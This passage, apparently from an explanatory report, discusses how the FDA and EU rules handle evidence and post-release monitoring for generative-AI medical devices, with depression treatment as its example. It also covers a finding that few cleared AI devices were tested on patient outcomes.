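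The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this because a study before release tests only one version. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises the practical objections that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in the past and that some of the monitoring may require new legal powers. The trade is particularly risky for depression treatment, where a harmful version may no longer be in use by the time its six-month results arrive.

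These proposals are not yet rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance.

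European Union rules formally require more. The Medical Device Regulation generally covers software that informs treatment decisions, even when a doctor makes the final choice. It requires manufacturers to plan clinical follow-up after release or justify leaving it out. But the follow-up needn't include a control group, so a company could collect thousands of improving symptom scores without learning whether its advice helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency's paper on AI in the lifecycle of medicines recommends monitoring only predictive performance.

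According to the medical news service epocrates, a 2026 paper by Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only three of the 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States had been tested on patient outcomes. The researchers want the FDA to require multicentre outcome trials after clearance. Until it does, they think health systems are best placed to vet AI tools against local standards and track their performance in use.
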